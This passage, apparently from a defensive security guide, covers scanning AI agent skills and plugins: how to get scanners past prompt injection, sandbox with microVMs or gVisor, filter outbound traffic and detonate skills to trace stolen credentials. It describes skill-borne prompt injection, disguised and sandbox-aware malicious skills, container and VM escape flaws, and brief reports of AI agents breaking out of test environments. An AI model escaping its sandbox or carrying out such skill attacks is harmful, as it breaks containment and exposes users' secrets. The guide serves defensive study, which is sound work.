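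SkillSieve detected all 100 of its adversarial samples, which used five kinds of disguise. However, Hou and Yang's example of encoded content scored 0.35 in the first layer, which passes anything below 0.3 without a model reading it. An attacker who could see the scores would need to lower that one by only slightly more than 0.05 to avoid model review.

Research on other AI systems suggests that defences that look strong in fixed tests often fail against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in October 2025, tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). Reported attack success rates were originally near zero for most of the defences, but exceeded 90% for most of them when the attacks were adapted to each one. Those that failed included spotlighting, a set of methods,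 including delimiters, for marking untrusted text. This is the strongest reason not to rely on delimiters or warnings alone, although the study predates current models and did not cover skill reviewers.

Newer models resist injection much better, but not completely. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, 2% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of coding scenarios. The 45% figure is more relevant to a skill reviewer, though the rate for reviewers could be higher or lower.

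With a floor, an attacker must get a single file past both the rules and the model. That should be harder than defeating either one, because a message written to persuade the model gives the rules more text to match. The program that Ji and colleagues built to defeat rule-based scanners suggests that rules alone won't stop attackers for long. An operator can measure the combined protection by giving testers a copy of the whole scanner, a fixed number of attempts and the same feedback that publishers receive. The operator then records the share of working malicious skills that pass at least once within that limit.

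## Isolating the analysis tool in a sandbox

Careful unpacking, strict parsing and a well-built model stage make it harder for an extension to take over the tool that analyses it. A sandbox limits the damage when one of these defences fails. The sandbox's designer should assume that an attacker controls the parser, or a server that the tool has started, and work out what the attacker could reach from there.

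On an ordinary laptop, a hijacked scanner has the same access as the user to files, passwords and the network, and it can alter the files that the next scan will use.

### What the sandbox has to guarantee

Taking those opportunities away one at a time gives six requirements.

- The sandbox contains no secrets, including access keys for the tool's own online services.
- It has no network access, including name lookups.
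- It can read the extension but not change it, so a hijacked stage can't alter the evidence for later ones.
- It has limits on memory, processor time, number of processes, disk space, output and total running time. The timer runs outside the sandbox, where hostile code can't stop it.
- It handles one extension, and the operator then destroys it.
- It returns results through a narrow channel, such as a short message with fixed fields.

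Alfred and Bob met the first two when they scanned Workloft's skills with SkillSpector, which they ran without environment variables or network access because it was also third-party code. Scanning one skill took about 3.5 seconds, so a 60-second limit would be generous for that scanner.

Keeping secrets out of a sandbox is harder when the same program needs the secrets and runs the untrusted code. Agent Scan needs a Snyk access token, which the user supplies in an environment variable. Snyk advises scanning unfamiliar configurations in a sandbox, which protects the user's laptop but puts the token in the same sandbox as the untrusted server. On Linux, a program can usually read the environment variables of other programs running under the same user account, so the server may be able to read the token.

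### The mechanisms and their boundaries

Most sandboxes on Linux depend on the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. Programs send it requests through system calls, such as one to open a file.

The simplest barrier is a separate process and user account for each stage. The kernel isolates each process's memory and enforces file permissions for each account, so a hijacked parser can't read a key that belongs to another account. It can still use the network and open any file that all users may read.

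Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. A process in an empty network namespace has no network connection, which is how Workloft kept SkillSpector offline. In a user namespace, a process can be root (the administrator account) inside the sandbox and an ordinary user outside it.

Control groups, or cgroups, limit memory, processor time and the number of processes. They don't restrict which files a process can read. They also don't limit how much disk space it fills, so the operator needs a disk quota or a fixed-size disk as well.

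A system-call filter specifies which calls the kernel refuses. Seccomp, the usual filter on Linux, can be very strict for a parser that has already opened its input. Seccomp can't read the text of a file path, so it can block all file opening but can't limit it to one folder. File-access rules can set that limit. An administrator can write them in AppArmor or SELinux, or a program can use Landlock to give up its own access before it reads anything hostile.

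A container combines several of these mechanisms with its own set of files. Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* explains that all containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel flaw that a container can reach threatens the whole machine.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the sandboxed program and the host. It runs as an ordinary program, and its main component, the Sentry, has its own code for every system call it supports. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a call straight through, and it can make only a small set of host calls itself. An attacker would usually have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host that those few calls can reach.

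A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps keep its memory separate from the host's. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs very small virtual machines called microVMs. According to AWS, their only devices are a virtual network card, a virtual disk and a one-button keyboard. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the host, and *Firecracker* (2020) describes a wrapper, the jailer, that restricts this process before the microVM starts.

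| Mechanism | What hostile code has to defeat | Start-up cost | Compatibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate user and process | File permissions, or any reachable flaw in the host kernel | Negligible | Runs almost anything |
| The same, with a call filter and file rules | A flaw in the kernel functions still allowed | Negligible | Breaks programs that need a blocked call |
| Container | The host kernel, or the software that sets up the container | Usually under a second | Nearly all Linux software |
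| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host through a few calls | Similar to a container, with no guest system to boot | Most Linux software, but few specialised kernel features |
| Firecracker | The virtual devices, or the host code behind them | About 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | Linux only, no graphics or AI accelerators |

The table doesn't show whether gVisor or Firecracker is stronger. According to gVisor's documentation, virtualisation hardware by itself makes a system neither more nor less secure, because the code that imitates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. gVisor's developers have an interest in making that argument, but a 2026 attack on Firecracker's host, described below, supports it. The more practical difference may be where each can run. gVisor works with Docker and Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers, on most Linux machines. Firecracker needs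 access to the processor's virtualisation features, which some rented cloud machines don't provide.

Start-up time is a poor reason to choose a container over a microVM. AWS says Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds with a minimal kernel. Unikraft, which sells a faster version, says a standard Linux system takes at least 330 milliseconds, which is still less than a tenth of the 3.5 seconds that Workloft's scanner needed per skill. At 330 milliseconds each, fresh microVMs for a crawl of 50,000 skills would add about 4.6 hours of machine time to 49 hours of scanning. The memory overhead is also small. *Firecracker* reports under 5 MB per microVM, not counting what the guest system uses.

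Operators can save more time by preparing one clean microVM, storing a snapshot of it and starting each analysis from a copy. Brooker (2025) explains that the copies can share memory, with each getting a private version of any page it writes to. He adds that random numbers need special care because the copies start out identical. If each copy generated the random delimiters that some tools place around an extension's text, two scans might use the same delimiter, and an attacker who had seen it in one scan could predict it in the other. The tool should therefore generate delimiters outside the copies.

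### Why a default container is a weak boundary

Docker and Kubernetes usually start containers with a program called runc. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three high-severity flaws in it. Linux presents some of the kernel's controls as files, and runc is supposed to stop a container from writing to the dangerous ones. Each flaw let an attacker bypass that restriction and take control of the host. Two of them affected every known version of runc.

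All three attacks needed a container with an unusual configuration, which an attacker could supply in a container image or in a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image. The attacks could therefore have worked against an analysis tool that builds an image from a plugin's Dockerfile, perhaps to start the plugin's MCP server, but not against one that always uses its own image and only copies the extension's files into it.

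Either a user namespace or a non-root account inside the container blocked attacks using the first two flaws, but Docker uses neither by default. For the third, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself has reduced rights. AppArmor and SELinux offered little protection, because the third flaw let an attacker bypass their rules. The earlier paper *Towards Improving Container Security* examined nine public escape exploits against container software and found that user namespaces stopped seven. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace insecure.

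A newer, much less serious runc flaw could let a malicious image make limited changes to the host's files (Sarai, 2026, *CVE-2026-41579*). According to Docker's *CVE-2026-41579*, the way Docker prepares images prevents the attack, but Podman and containerd, two other container systems, lack this protection. The flaw is fixed in runc 1.3.6 and 1.4.3, which were released after the November repairs.

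Updating runc does not fix kernel flaws. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes one in the code for local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Docker's and Kubernetes' standard system call filters allow these sockets, so hostile code in a container could reach the flaw and become root on the host. Namespaces and cgroups did not prevent this. The kernel's developers published a fix on 6 August, but 48 days later Ubuntu had not released it to users, and working attack code was already public.

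This was one of several such flaws in 2026. *18 лет в ядре Linux* (Antipov, 2026) reports another that had been in the kernel for 18 years, and *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* (Krčmář) reports one called GhostLock. DepthFirst, the security firm that published the attack on local sockets, found the flaw with an AI model and argues that AI has made container escapes too easy for anyone to rely on containers as a security boundary. The firm develops AI for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits from this view, but the run of discoveries supports the view. DepthFirst recommends microVMs for untrusted code, since an attacker who compromises the kernel inside one still has to escape the virtual machine.

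### MicroVMs fail too, less often

Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. It offered up to $1 million in prizes for breaking out of the microVM (Vercel, 2026). Escaping only from the container didn't count, because Vercel regards the container as a convenience for developers and assumes that hostile code already controls the microVM's kernel.

Within days, researcher Paulos Yibelo found a flaw, nicknamed PwnEscape, that let code in a microVM read the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo demonstrated this on Vercel's live service, reading about 32 bytes per network packet. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown access to a customer's data. On test machines, Yibelo could also crash the host, and Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* describes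 taking full control of a test host from a Firecracker microVM. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, and Firecracker's own code worked as designed.

The PwnEscape attack relied on packets that the microVM sent, so it should not have worked against a microVM with no virtual network card. Removing the network therefore prevents theft and also keeps the attacker from reaching a large amount of host code. PwnEscape is also a reason an analysis service should keep its keys on a different physical machine from the microVMs that run hostile code. An access key may be only a few dozen bytes long, so even a slow leak of host memory could expose one.

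InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that kernel flaws weakened the isolation of traditional virtual machines, while Firecracker contained the AI agents better but not completely. It recommends virtual machines that have few features and receive security updates quickly.

How much isolation an operator needs depends on what the tool does. A developer who only wants to parse a skill can reasonably use a rootless container with no network and a strict system-call filter, since a malicious skill would need to exploit flaws in both the parser and the kernel to escape. Starting an unknown MCP server lets an attacker run code without a parser flaw, so it should be done in a microVM or gVisor. A marketplace should use a microVM or gVisor for both jobs, because control of its verdicts is worth far more to an attacker than control of one laptop.

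### A layout for the release-notes example

The operator could divide the analysis of the release-notes plugin among five components, each with only the access it needs.

1. A coordinator computes a fingerprint of the archive, creates a fresh sandbox for each stage and enforces the time limits. It never opens the archive.
2. An intake process unpacks the archive onto an empty disk of fixed size. It has no network access, and the disk becomes read-only when it finishes.
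3. A parser reads the files, applies the fixed rules and writes records in a simple format. It has no network access either, and can't write anywhere except to its output.
4. A model caller receives text from those records and sends it to the model provider. It holds the API key but never opens the raw files, so a malformed header or document can't reach a parser that runs beside the key.
5. An execution machine, which is a microVM on separate hardware, receives a copy of the files and starts the script or server if the operator wants to observe it. It has no keys.

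The coordinator then combines the results and applies the deterministic floor. The separate fetcher collects the linked style guide beforehand.

| Part under the attacker's control | What the attacker gains | What stays protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake process | False files for every later stage, and so a false verdict | Keys, the network and other extensions |
| Parser | Missing or invented findings, and text chosen to mislead the model | Keys, the network and other extensions |
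| Model caller | The API key, the model budget and a false review | Severe findings from the fixed rules |
| Execution machine | A false record of what the program did | Keys, and the host unless the microVM fails |
| Coordinator | Any verdict, and perhaps the publishing system | Very little |

The coordinator is the only component that has to be trusted, so it should be small. It also has to treat every message from the other components as hostile. Messages in a strict format with a size limit are much safer than a shared folder, where a hijacked parser could leave a link to one of the coordinator's own files. Returning a whole disk image is riskier still, because the host's kernel would have to interpret a file system that the attacker may have altered. gVisor's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that use malicious file-system images.

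The deterministic floor can't protect a finding that a compromised parser deletes before reporting it. The coordinator can catch careless attempts to hide findings by comparing the intake process's list of files with the parser's. A high-risk service could run two unrelated parsers and investigate when their results differ.

A compromised model caller that stayed in use could also falsify reviews of other people's extensions. The operator should restart it for each extension and give it a dedicated key with a low spending limit.

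Isolation doesn't make a verdict correct, even if every boundary holds. gVisor's documentation makes a similar point: "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." Cisco's scanner would have accepted the excuse in Trail of Bits' configuration skill in any sandbox, because the excuse was part of the text the model was meant to analyse. Isolation doesn't make the scanner's report safer to read either, since quoted passages and file names leave the sandbox with the results.

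### Filtering what leaves

The intake process, the parser and usually the execution machine can run without network access. The model caller has to reach the model provider, so it needs an outbound filter that blocks all other traffic. The filter has to run outside the sandbox, because code that gains root inside could switch it off.

Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that hostile code often doesn't need to escape the sandbox, because it can send out whatever it can read through a single overlooked network path. Vercel, which published the essay, sells a network filter, but its own documentation shows how easily a path can go unnoticed.

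Domain name lookups are easy to miss, but code can hide data in the names it looks up. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that a policy that only lists permitted IP addresses leaves lookups unrestricted, even if all the addresses are private. Vercel's "deny-all" setting also blocks lookups, but its default setting allows everything. According to E2B, another sandbox service, using any domain name in one of its rules automatically allows access to Google's public name server. E2B's *Internet access* adds that a permitted name server can receive all kinds of traffic, not just lookups.

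Filters can also allow connections to the wrong site. For ordinary permitted domains, Vercel's filter reads the site name at the start of an encrypted connection but not the request inside. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, so the request may name a different site from the one the filter approved. Vercel advises permitting only narrow, single-purpose hosts. The filter can also decrypt the request and correct the name, but it then handles the request's unencrypted contents.

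Data can still leak through a correctly identified destination if it accepts uploads. Code-hosting and storage sites do, and some model providers let customers store files. An attacker who takes over the model caller could upload text to their own account with the same provider. To prevent this, the filter can insert the operator's key, replacing any key the model caller supplied, so the model caller no longer has to hold one. The operator should also limit requests to the one function the tool uses. In Vercel's system this takes an explicit final rule, because a request to a permitted domain goes through unchanged if it matches none of that domain's rules.

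The filter cannot stop every leak. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) covers research by the security firm AIR, which got an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one as a side effect of checking a digital certificate. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so the filter had nothing to block. AIR had found no sign of real attacks but said that Vercel did not yet know how to fix the problem.

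Package services are another risk, because installing software seems to require access to one. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 by exploiting flaws in a package service they had permission to use. If the release-notes server needs packages, the execution machine should use copies the fetcher has already downloaded.

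## Running a skill to observe what it does

A malicious skill must still cause the same harmful actions when its files are disguised. To steal a password, for example, it must cause something to read the password and send it off the computer. Ji and colleagues, whose program got disguised skills past most scanners, therefore also built SkillDetonate, which runs each skill in a sandbox and looks for such actions.

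Running a skill can also show whether its documentation is true. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called oura-briefing whose documentation said it would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. A model reviewer accepted this claim, but the script contained no such check. When the researchers ran the skill without confirming, it deleted the decoy files they had planted.

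### Why a skill is harder to run than ordinary malware

An analyst can start most malicious programs by opening them, but a skill does nothing until an agent loads it for a matching request. The analyst has to invent that request, and its wording influences which instructions the agent follows and which scripts it runs. The agent also improvises many of its commands, as Taneja and Weber found, so two runs of the same skill can differ. The agent may also recognise a harmful instruction and refuse it, which protects a real user but prevents the analyst from observing what the instruction would have done.

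*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly all of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in a sandbox. A model that read the skills' files found signs that half of the skills could run shell commands, but only 518 (8%) were seen doing so in the sandbox. This is probably mainly because one session uses only a small part of a skill, but the model may also have overestimated what some skills can do.

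### How SkillDetonate works

SkillDetonate installs the skill in a Docker container, where an ordinary coding agent (OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) uses it. eBPF, a monitoring feature of the Linux kernel, records the system calls of every program in the container. SkillDetonate bases its verdict on these records, not on the agent's opinion of the skill. Ideally, an operator would put the container inside a microVM.

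A layer between the container and its files controls what each program can read:

- For the skill's own files, it returns the real contents.
- For a file on a list of sensitive paths, such as a password file, it returns a unique marker like #data1. No real secret is ever read.
- For any other file outside the skill, it reports that the file doesn't exist.

SkillDetonate then builds a graph from the system calls, with files and running programs as its nodes. If a program reads a sensitive file, SkillDetonate marks the program and every file it writes afterwards. It also marks any program that reads one of those files. Because this tracking ignores what the files contain, compressing or encrypting the data doesn't hide it. A separate check follows individual values within a program, in case one program both encodes the data and sends it.

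System calls can't show what happens to data inside the agent's language model, which might read a password in one step and put it in a command several steps later. The markers mostly solve this problem, because if #data1 appears in a later command, it must have come from the file that returned it. The method could still fail if the model described or re-encoded the marker instead of copying it.

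Some disguised skills contain only an innocent-looking cover and a small decoding program, which writes the real instructions once the agent runs it. SkillDetonate treats every file a skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. If a new file looks like written instructions, for example because its name ends in .md, the tool gives it to the agent in the same session. When Ji and colleagues removed this step, detection of skills packed this way fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

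SkillDetonate produces findings by checking the records against two policies. The confidentiality policy forbids sending data from a sensitive file to any destination not on a trusted list. The integrity policy allows a skill to write only to permitted folders, such as its own, and forbids it from installing or running programs from untrusted sources. The data tracking mainly prevents false alarms. Without it, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks but flagged 16% of harmless skills instead of 2%.

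### One marker, from file to upload

Suppose the script in the release-notes skill tries to steal the user's cloud password.

1. The agent follows SKILL.md and starts the script.
2. The script opens the file where cloud passwords are usually kept. The file layer returns #data1 and records which file the marker stands for.
3. The script compresses and encodes what it received, then saves the result in the skill's folder. The characters "#data1" no longer appear anywhere, but the graph marks the new file because the script had read a sensitive one.
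4. A second program reads the new file, so the graph marks that program as well.
5. The second program tries to upload the data to an outside server. The server isn't on the trusted list, and SkillDetonate reports a confidentiality violation.

SkillDetonate reports the upload but does not block it, so the server would receive a scrambled marker. The user loses nothing, but the server's owner learns that somebody has run the skill. An operator can prevent this with an outbound filter, which blocks the upload while the attempt still appears in the records.

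However, *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that blocking an action in a sandbox also prevents every later step that depends on it, so the analyst can't observe those steps. A fake server that accepts the upload and sends a plausible reply avoids both problems, but someone has to build it.

### What the tests found

Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with the same agent, which they asked only whether each skill was malicious. Their first dataset, SkillJect, has 150 malicious skills, excluding social-engineering attacks. The second has real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. They tested each skill in its original form, with its suspicious parts rewritten, and packed behind a cover. VulMask is a disguise method from another research team.

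| Test | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillJect, original | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| SkillJect, rewritten | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SkillJect, packed | 95.3% | 24.0% | 78.7% |
| SkillJect, VulMask | 89.3% | 84.7% | 38.0% |
| Real skills, original | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Real skills, rewritten | 83.8% | 10.1% | 79.4% |
| Real skills, packed | 90.5% | 9.6% | 56.6% |
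| Harmless skills flagged | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Time per skill | 153 s | 21 s | 38 s |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 97%, which is the average of the first three rows. Including VulMask lowers it to 94.8%. The average for real skills is 87.3%. The false positive rate of 2% comes from three alerts on 150 harmless samples (50 skills in three forms each), so the true rate could easily be a few points higher.

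The 87.3% detection rate for real skills also covers only part of MalSkillBench, because Ji and colleagues kept only the 622 of its 703 skills whose harm they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They argue that this makes the rate conservative. But an operator who scanned all 703 with the same setup would probably miss most of the other 81, and missing all of them would lower the rate to about 77%.

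Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on real, undisguised skills. Ji and colleagues label this version of the scanner "static", but it used about 5,600 tokens per skill, so it probably used a language model. Guo and colleagues found similarly high recall on the real skills, 98.2%, only when Cisco's scanner used a model. The comparison suggests running both kinds of tool, since a file scanner quickly catches known campaigns and a sandbox catches skills rewritten to evade the scanner.

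In a marketplace where 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious, SkillDetonate's rates would produce about 87 correct alerts and 198 false ones. About 31% of alerts would be correct, compared with 4% for Cisco's rules in the earlier estimate. SkillDetonate takes longer than Cisco's scanner, but one machine could still keep up with ClawHub's February rate of 500 uploads a day, running each day's submissions in about 21 hours. A researcher with 50,000 skills would need about 2,100 machine-hours, compared with 290 using Cisco's scanner.

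### The attacks it missed

Ji and colleagues investigated every miss among the real skills. In most cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. In others, the attack needed something the sandbox lacked, such as an access key, an account or a server that was still online, and the skill silently did nothing. A few skills ran past the 900-second limit.

They conclude that none of these is a flaw in the tool's design. That is fair for the data tracking, which seems to work well whenever the harmful action happens. But it makes little difference to a marketplace, which would publish the skill either way. They call the first cause the deepest open problem and propose a "force-execution agent", a model trained to follow every instruction and branch in a skill. Malware analysts already do something similar when they force ordinary programs down branches that would not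 otherwise run. Such an agent would catch more attacks, but it might also raise alarms about actions no normal agent would take.

### What a run can miss, and what helps

Running a skill on generic tasks finds very little because those tasks rarely trigger malicious behaviour. When Li and colleagues tested skills without first reading the files for clues, they caught between 2% and 8% of the malicious ones on three benchmarks. Their full method caught between 95% and 99.5%. It first lists suspicious behaviours in the files, then writes a task and prepares an environment meant to trigger each one. On one benchmark, this took 119 seconds and about 188,000 input tokens per skill, more than ten times SkillDetonate's token use.

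Repeating the run also helps if the agent's choices vary. If the agent follows a harmful instruction in 40% of runs and the runs are independent, three runs have a 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% chance of revealing it. Repetition doesn't help with scripts that no instruction mentions. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with such a setup script, which permanently changes the agent's configuration if anyone runs it. An analyst can run every script directly, but many will fail without the right input.

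**Missing services and operating systems.** A skill that reads email needs a mailbox, and one written for a Mac may do nothing on Linux. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) replaces such services with simple imitations, including a fake Gmail command and fake Mac commands, which record how the skill tries to use them. Each imitation takes work to build and maintain. The tool also uses a model to diagnose failed runs and try again, for instance with more time or with network access. Operators should be careful about allowing network access, because a hostile skill could be written to fail until it gets a connection, and a fake network would be safer.

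**Delayed or conditional harm.** One real skill in MalSkillBench, project-init, adds a hook that makes every later agent session download and run the attacker's code. During the first session, the only sign is a change to a settings file. SkillDetonate's integrity policy should catch that change if the file is outside the permitted folders. A skill that waits for a certain date, or for its tenth use, may leave no sign before then. Analysts can move the sandbox's clock forward and run several sessions, but they can't try every condition.

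Malware has long checked for signs of a sandbox and withheld its harmful behaviour when it found them. Ji and colleagues warn that a skill can instruct the agent to work out whether it is in a test, or to stop before the harmful step. Markers such as "#data1" may also reveal the test, since no real password file contains them.

A decoy secret, also called a canary credential, has the format of a real key but opens nothing. Its format makes it harder to recognise than a marker and lets it work with scripts that check the format before continuing. A tool can still track it through the graph as it would a marker. Li and colleagues add only the decoys that a suspected behaviour needs. When they left decoys out, their average F1 score on two benchmarks fell from 96% to 85%. Making the whole machine look used, with documents, a browser history and working accounts, takes much more effort, and a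 determined attacker may still find a difference from a real one.

A skill can make an agent give biased advice or recommend a bad software package without touching a sensitive file, so the system calls look normal. Liu and colleagues tested their attack, which works through package recommendations, against SandyClaw. This commercial sandbox records the model's actions, network requests, file writes and attempts to read environment variables, and it can have a language model analyse the record. That analysis may catch bad advice, but it has the weaknesses of a model reviewer.

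### Telling the skill's actions from the agent's

An agent reads files and runs commands even without a skill, so the skill may not have caused a recorded action. Pandey and colleagues ran most skills without a control. In a smaller group that had one, the agent used the shell and read environment variables in every control run, so observing those two actions gave no information about the skill.

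Li and colleagues run each test with and without the skill, and with and without the decoy, for four runs in total. An action counts against the skill only if it was completed, doesn't also occur in the control run, and isn't needed for the advertised task. Without the control comparison, the average false positive rate on two benchmarks rose from 3.2% to 10%.

Controls also help confirm ordinary security flaws. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes tests in which an agent tried each attack three times, with canary credentials and no outside network access. The researchers then reran every exploited skill under two conditions to find out whether the flaw was in the skill's own code or whether the agent's shell had made the attack possible.

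### How other runtime auditors compare

The main difference between these tools is what they accept as evidence.

| Auditor | What counts against a skill | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillDetonate | A forbidden data flow, write or installation | 87.3% of 622 real skills, averaged over three forms | 2.0% on SkillJect |
| SkillSentry | A completed action that the skill caused and its task doesn't need | 94.7% on MalSkillBench | 2.3% on MalSkillBench |
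| Runtime Skill Audit | Harmful logic in the record, even if the agent refused to run it | 44 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) | A model's judgement of the files, rule findings and run | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The percentages come from different collections, so they don't establish a ranking. The last two tests are also small, and a 95% confidence interval for 44 out of 50 runs from about 76% to 94%.

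Requiring a completed action keeps false alarms low, but the sandbox then has to make the attack happen. Lan and Xiao's tool doesn't require a completed action. In one case, the agent read a script that would have sent its login details to a remote server, recognised the danger and refused to run it. The tool gave the verdict "harmful blocked" and counted the skill as malicious. SkillDetonate would probably have missed this skill. But Lan and Xiao's verdict depends on how the agent interprets the script, and a persuasive comment could mislead the agent.

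Truong-Le and colleagues go further and tell the agent, Claude Opus 4.8, to skip anything unsafe and record what it skipped. A refusal counts as evidence of intent if the tool can trace the refused instruction to one of the skill's files, though it doesn't prove that the skill would have done harm. With the skill's text alone, their model caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of 60 harmless ones. With evidence from the run, it caught 63 malicious skills and flagged 5 harmless ones. Adding findings from fixed rules raised the number caught to 68 without adding false alarms.

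A model can misjudge a skill even with good runtime evidence. One of the five falsely flagged skills, research-lookup, tells users to install a vendor's program and uses an access key for its normal work. The run scored 27.5, below the tool's threshold of 35, and the installation step was described as benign in one of the report's findings. The model still rated the skill malicious, with a score of 92.

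None of these tests involved an attacker who was trying to defeat the sandbox. Lan and Xiao had a program revise 20 malicious skills over several rounds. Their tool still caught 19 or 20 in each round, while the number caught by two file scanners fell to zero. But the program chose its revisions by how well they fooled file scanners, and Ji and colleagues also designed their disguises for file scanners. The results show that tricks against file scanners don't carry over well to sandboxes, but an attacker who could practise against the sandbox might do much better.

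### How MalSkillBench checked its attacks

Guo and colleagues ran skills to verify the generated attacks in their benchmark. They ran OpenCode in a container for up to 360 seconds, gave it a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, and recorded system calls and file changes. Each generated skill came with a list of signs to look for, such as a particular server address. A skill passed if one of those signs appeared, or if a model that read the evidence was at least 70% confident that the expected behaviour had occurred. A program rewrote failed skills up to three times.

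Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for attacks written as instructions. An auditor is unlikely to do as well, because it doesn't have a list of what to look for.

The check is also weaker for written attacks because they leave no trace in the system calls. The team relied instead on the agent's replies and accepted a refusal as confirmation that the skill contained an attack. The benchmark's 1,300 verified attacks of this kind therefore include some that may never have worked on any agent. A scanner should still flag them, but a sandbox that reports only completed harm could miss them even if its report is accurate. Two researchers reviewed 300 of the generated skills by hand and agreed with every label.

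### Why a trial run in a real workspace is not a safe test

Trying a new skill once to see what it does is risky because, as PromptArmor points out, the harm has probably already happened by the time the agent has run a malicious skill. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork does a similar trial run after its security scan. The check usually runs in the same app the skill was written for, so a malicious skill can attack the agent that is testing it.

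A skill can steal a password in a single run in a real workspace, and deleting the skill afterwards doesn't get the password back. Deletion may not undo other changes either. The hook that project-init adds keeps working after the user stops using the skill.

The user also learns little from a run that seems to go well, because a malicious skill can produce good release notes while a script copies files in the background. Without a record of system calls or a control run, the user sees only the notes. Anyone who needs to try an unfamiliar skill should run it in a disposable virtual machine with sample files and no real accounts, and delete the machine afterwards.

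## Verdicts, reports and changes after review

A tool may report "no findings" because it read the whole extension and found nothing wrong, or because it never opened the harmful file. The second happened when Trail of Bits gave Cisco's scanner a skill with altered compiled Python. The scanner's fixed analysers did not examine the compiled file, but the scanner still rated the skill "SAFE", listed no findings and set the "is_safe" field to true. A program that checked only that field would have accepted the skill.

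Some tools, such as Mondoo's skillcheck, return the same result for a skill they have no data on as for one in which they found no problems. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub displays "No VirusTotal findings" when it has no antivirus results to summarise, and a user could easily think this means a scan found nothing harmful.

### Three results instead of two

A tool can avoid this confusion by returning one of three results, which it considers in this order:

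1. Harmful: at least one stage found severe evidence of harm.
2. Not fully analysed: no stage found such evidence, but a required check did not finish or a file remained unread.
3. No harm found: every required check finished on every file and found nothing severe.

Because "harmful" comes first, an attacker can't erase a severe finding by crashing a later stage. The second result lets a tool fail closed without accusing the publisher. Even a "harmful" verdict should only put the extension on hold until a person reviews it, since most severe findings on a real marketplace are false alarms.

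The result needs a coverage record that lists the extension's fingerprint, how much of each file the tool read, how each stage ended, the versions of the rules and model, and any outside material the tool did not examine.

Suppose the parser times out on the script in the release-notes plugin, and the model reviewer refuses to answer. The coverage record might look like this:

| Check | Applied to | Outcome |
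| --- | --- | --- |
| Text patterns | All files and the stored style guide | Finished, no findings |
| Syntax-tree and taint rules | Python script | Timed out after 10 seconds |
| Model review | All files and the stored style guide | Refused |
| Server declaration | Launch command | Read as text, server not started |

The correct result is "not fully analysed", because the text patterns can't follow a password from a file to an upload, and both checks that might have detected a theft failed. A tool with only two possible results would count zero findings and return "clean".

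The operator could then allow the parser 60 seconds and send the text to a different model service. If the taint rules find that the script uploads a password, the result becomes "harmful". If both checks finish and find nothing, the result becomes "no harm found", and the record still shows that nobody started the server.

The operator has to decide in advance which checks are required. If the required checks included starting every server, an offline tool could never return "no harm found" for a plugin with a server, and users would soon ignore "not fully analysed". If the operator required very few checks, "no harm found" would be nearly as ambiguous as "clean".

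ClawHub already separates some of these cases. Its audit statuses include "Pending" for audits still running and "Error" for those it could not complete. It also hides low-confidence findings from the public summary, so a "Pass" doesn't always mean the scanners found nothing.

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* says that its scanner for business customers blocks a skill until the scan finishes, but gives only a "warn" result if Claude can't fully verify the skill. A coverage record would show an administrator which file to read before allowing such a skill, which matters because allowing it also removes the warning for everyone else with access. The permission covers only that version, and Anthropic scans the next one.

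### The report as a target

A report usually quotes the extension, so it can carry an attacker's text to a new reader. ClawHub's findings include the relevant passage from the skill. Cisco's finding about Trail of Bits' configuration skill included the attacker's address in the description and the code excerpt, and repeated the author's claim that the address was already public.

The danger depends on where the report appears.

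| Where the report appears | What copied text could do | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | Load an image from the attacker's server, or run a script in the reader's browser | Convert markup characters so that the browser displays them as text |
| Terminal | Hide or overwrite a warning | Replace each control character with a visible code |
| Log or data file | Forge an extra entry | Write the file with a standard encoder for its format |
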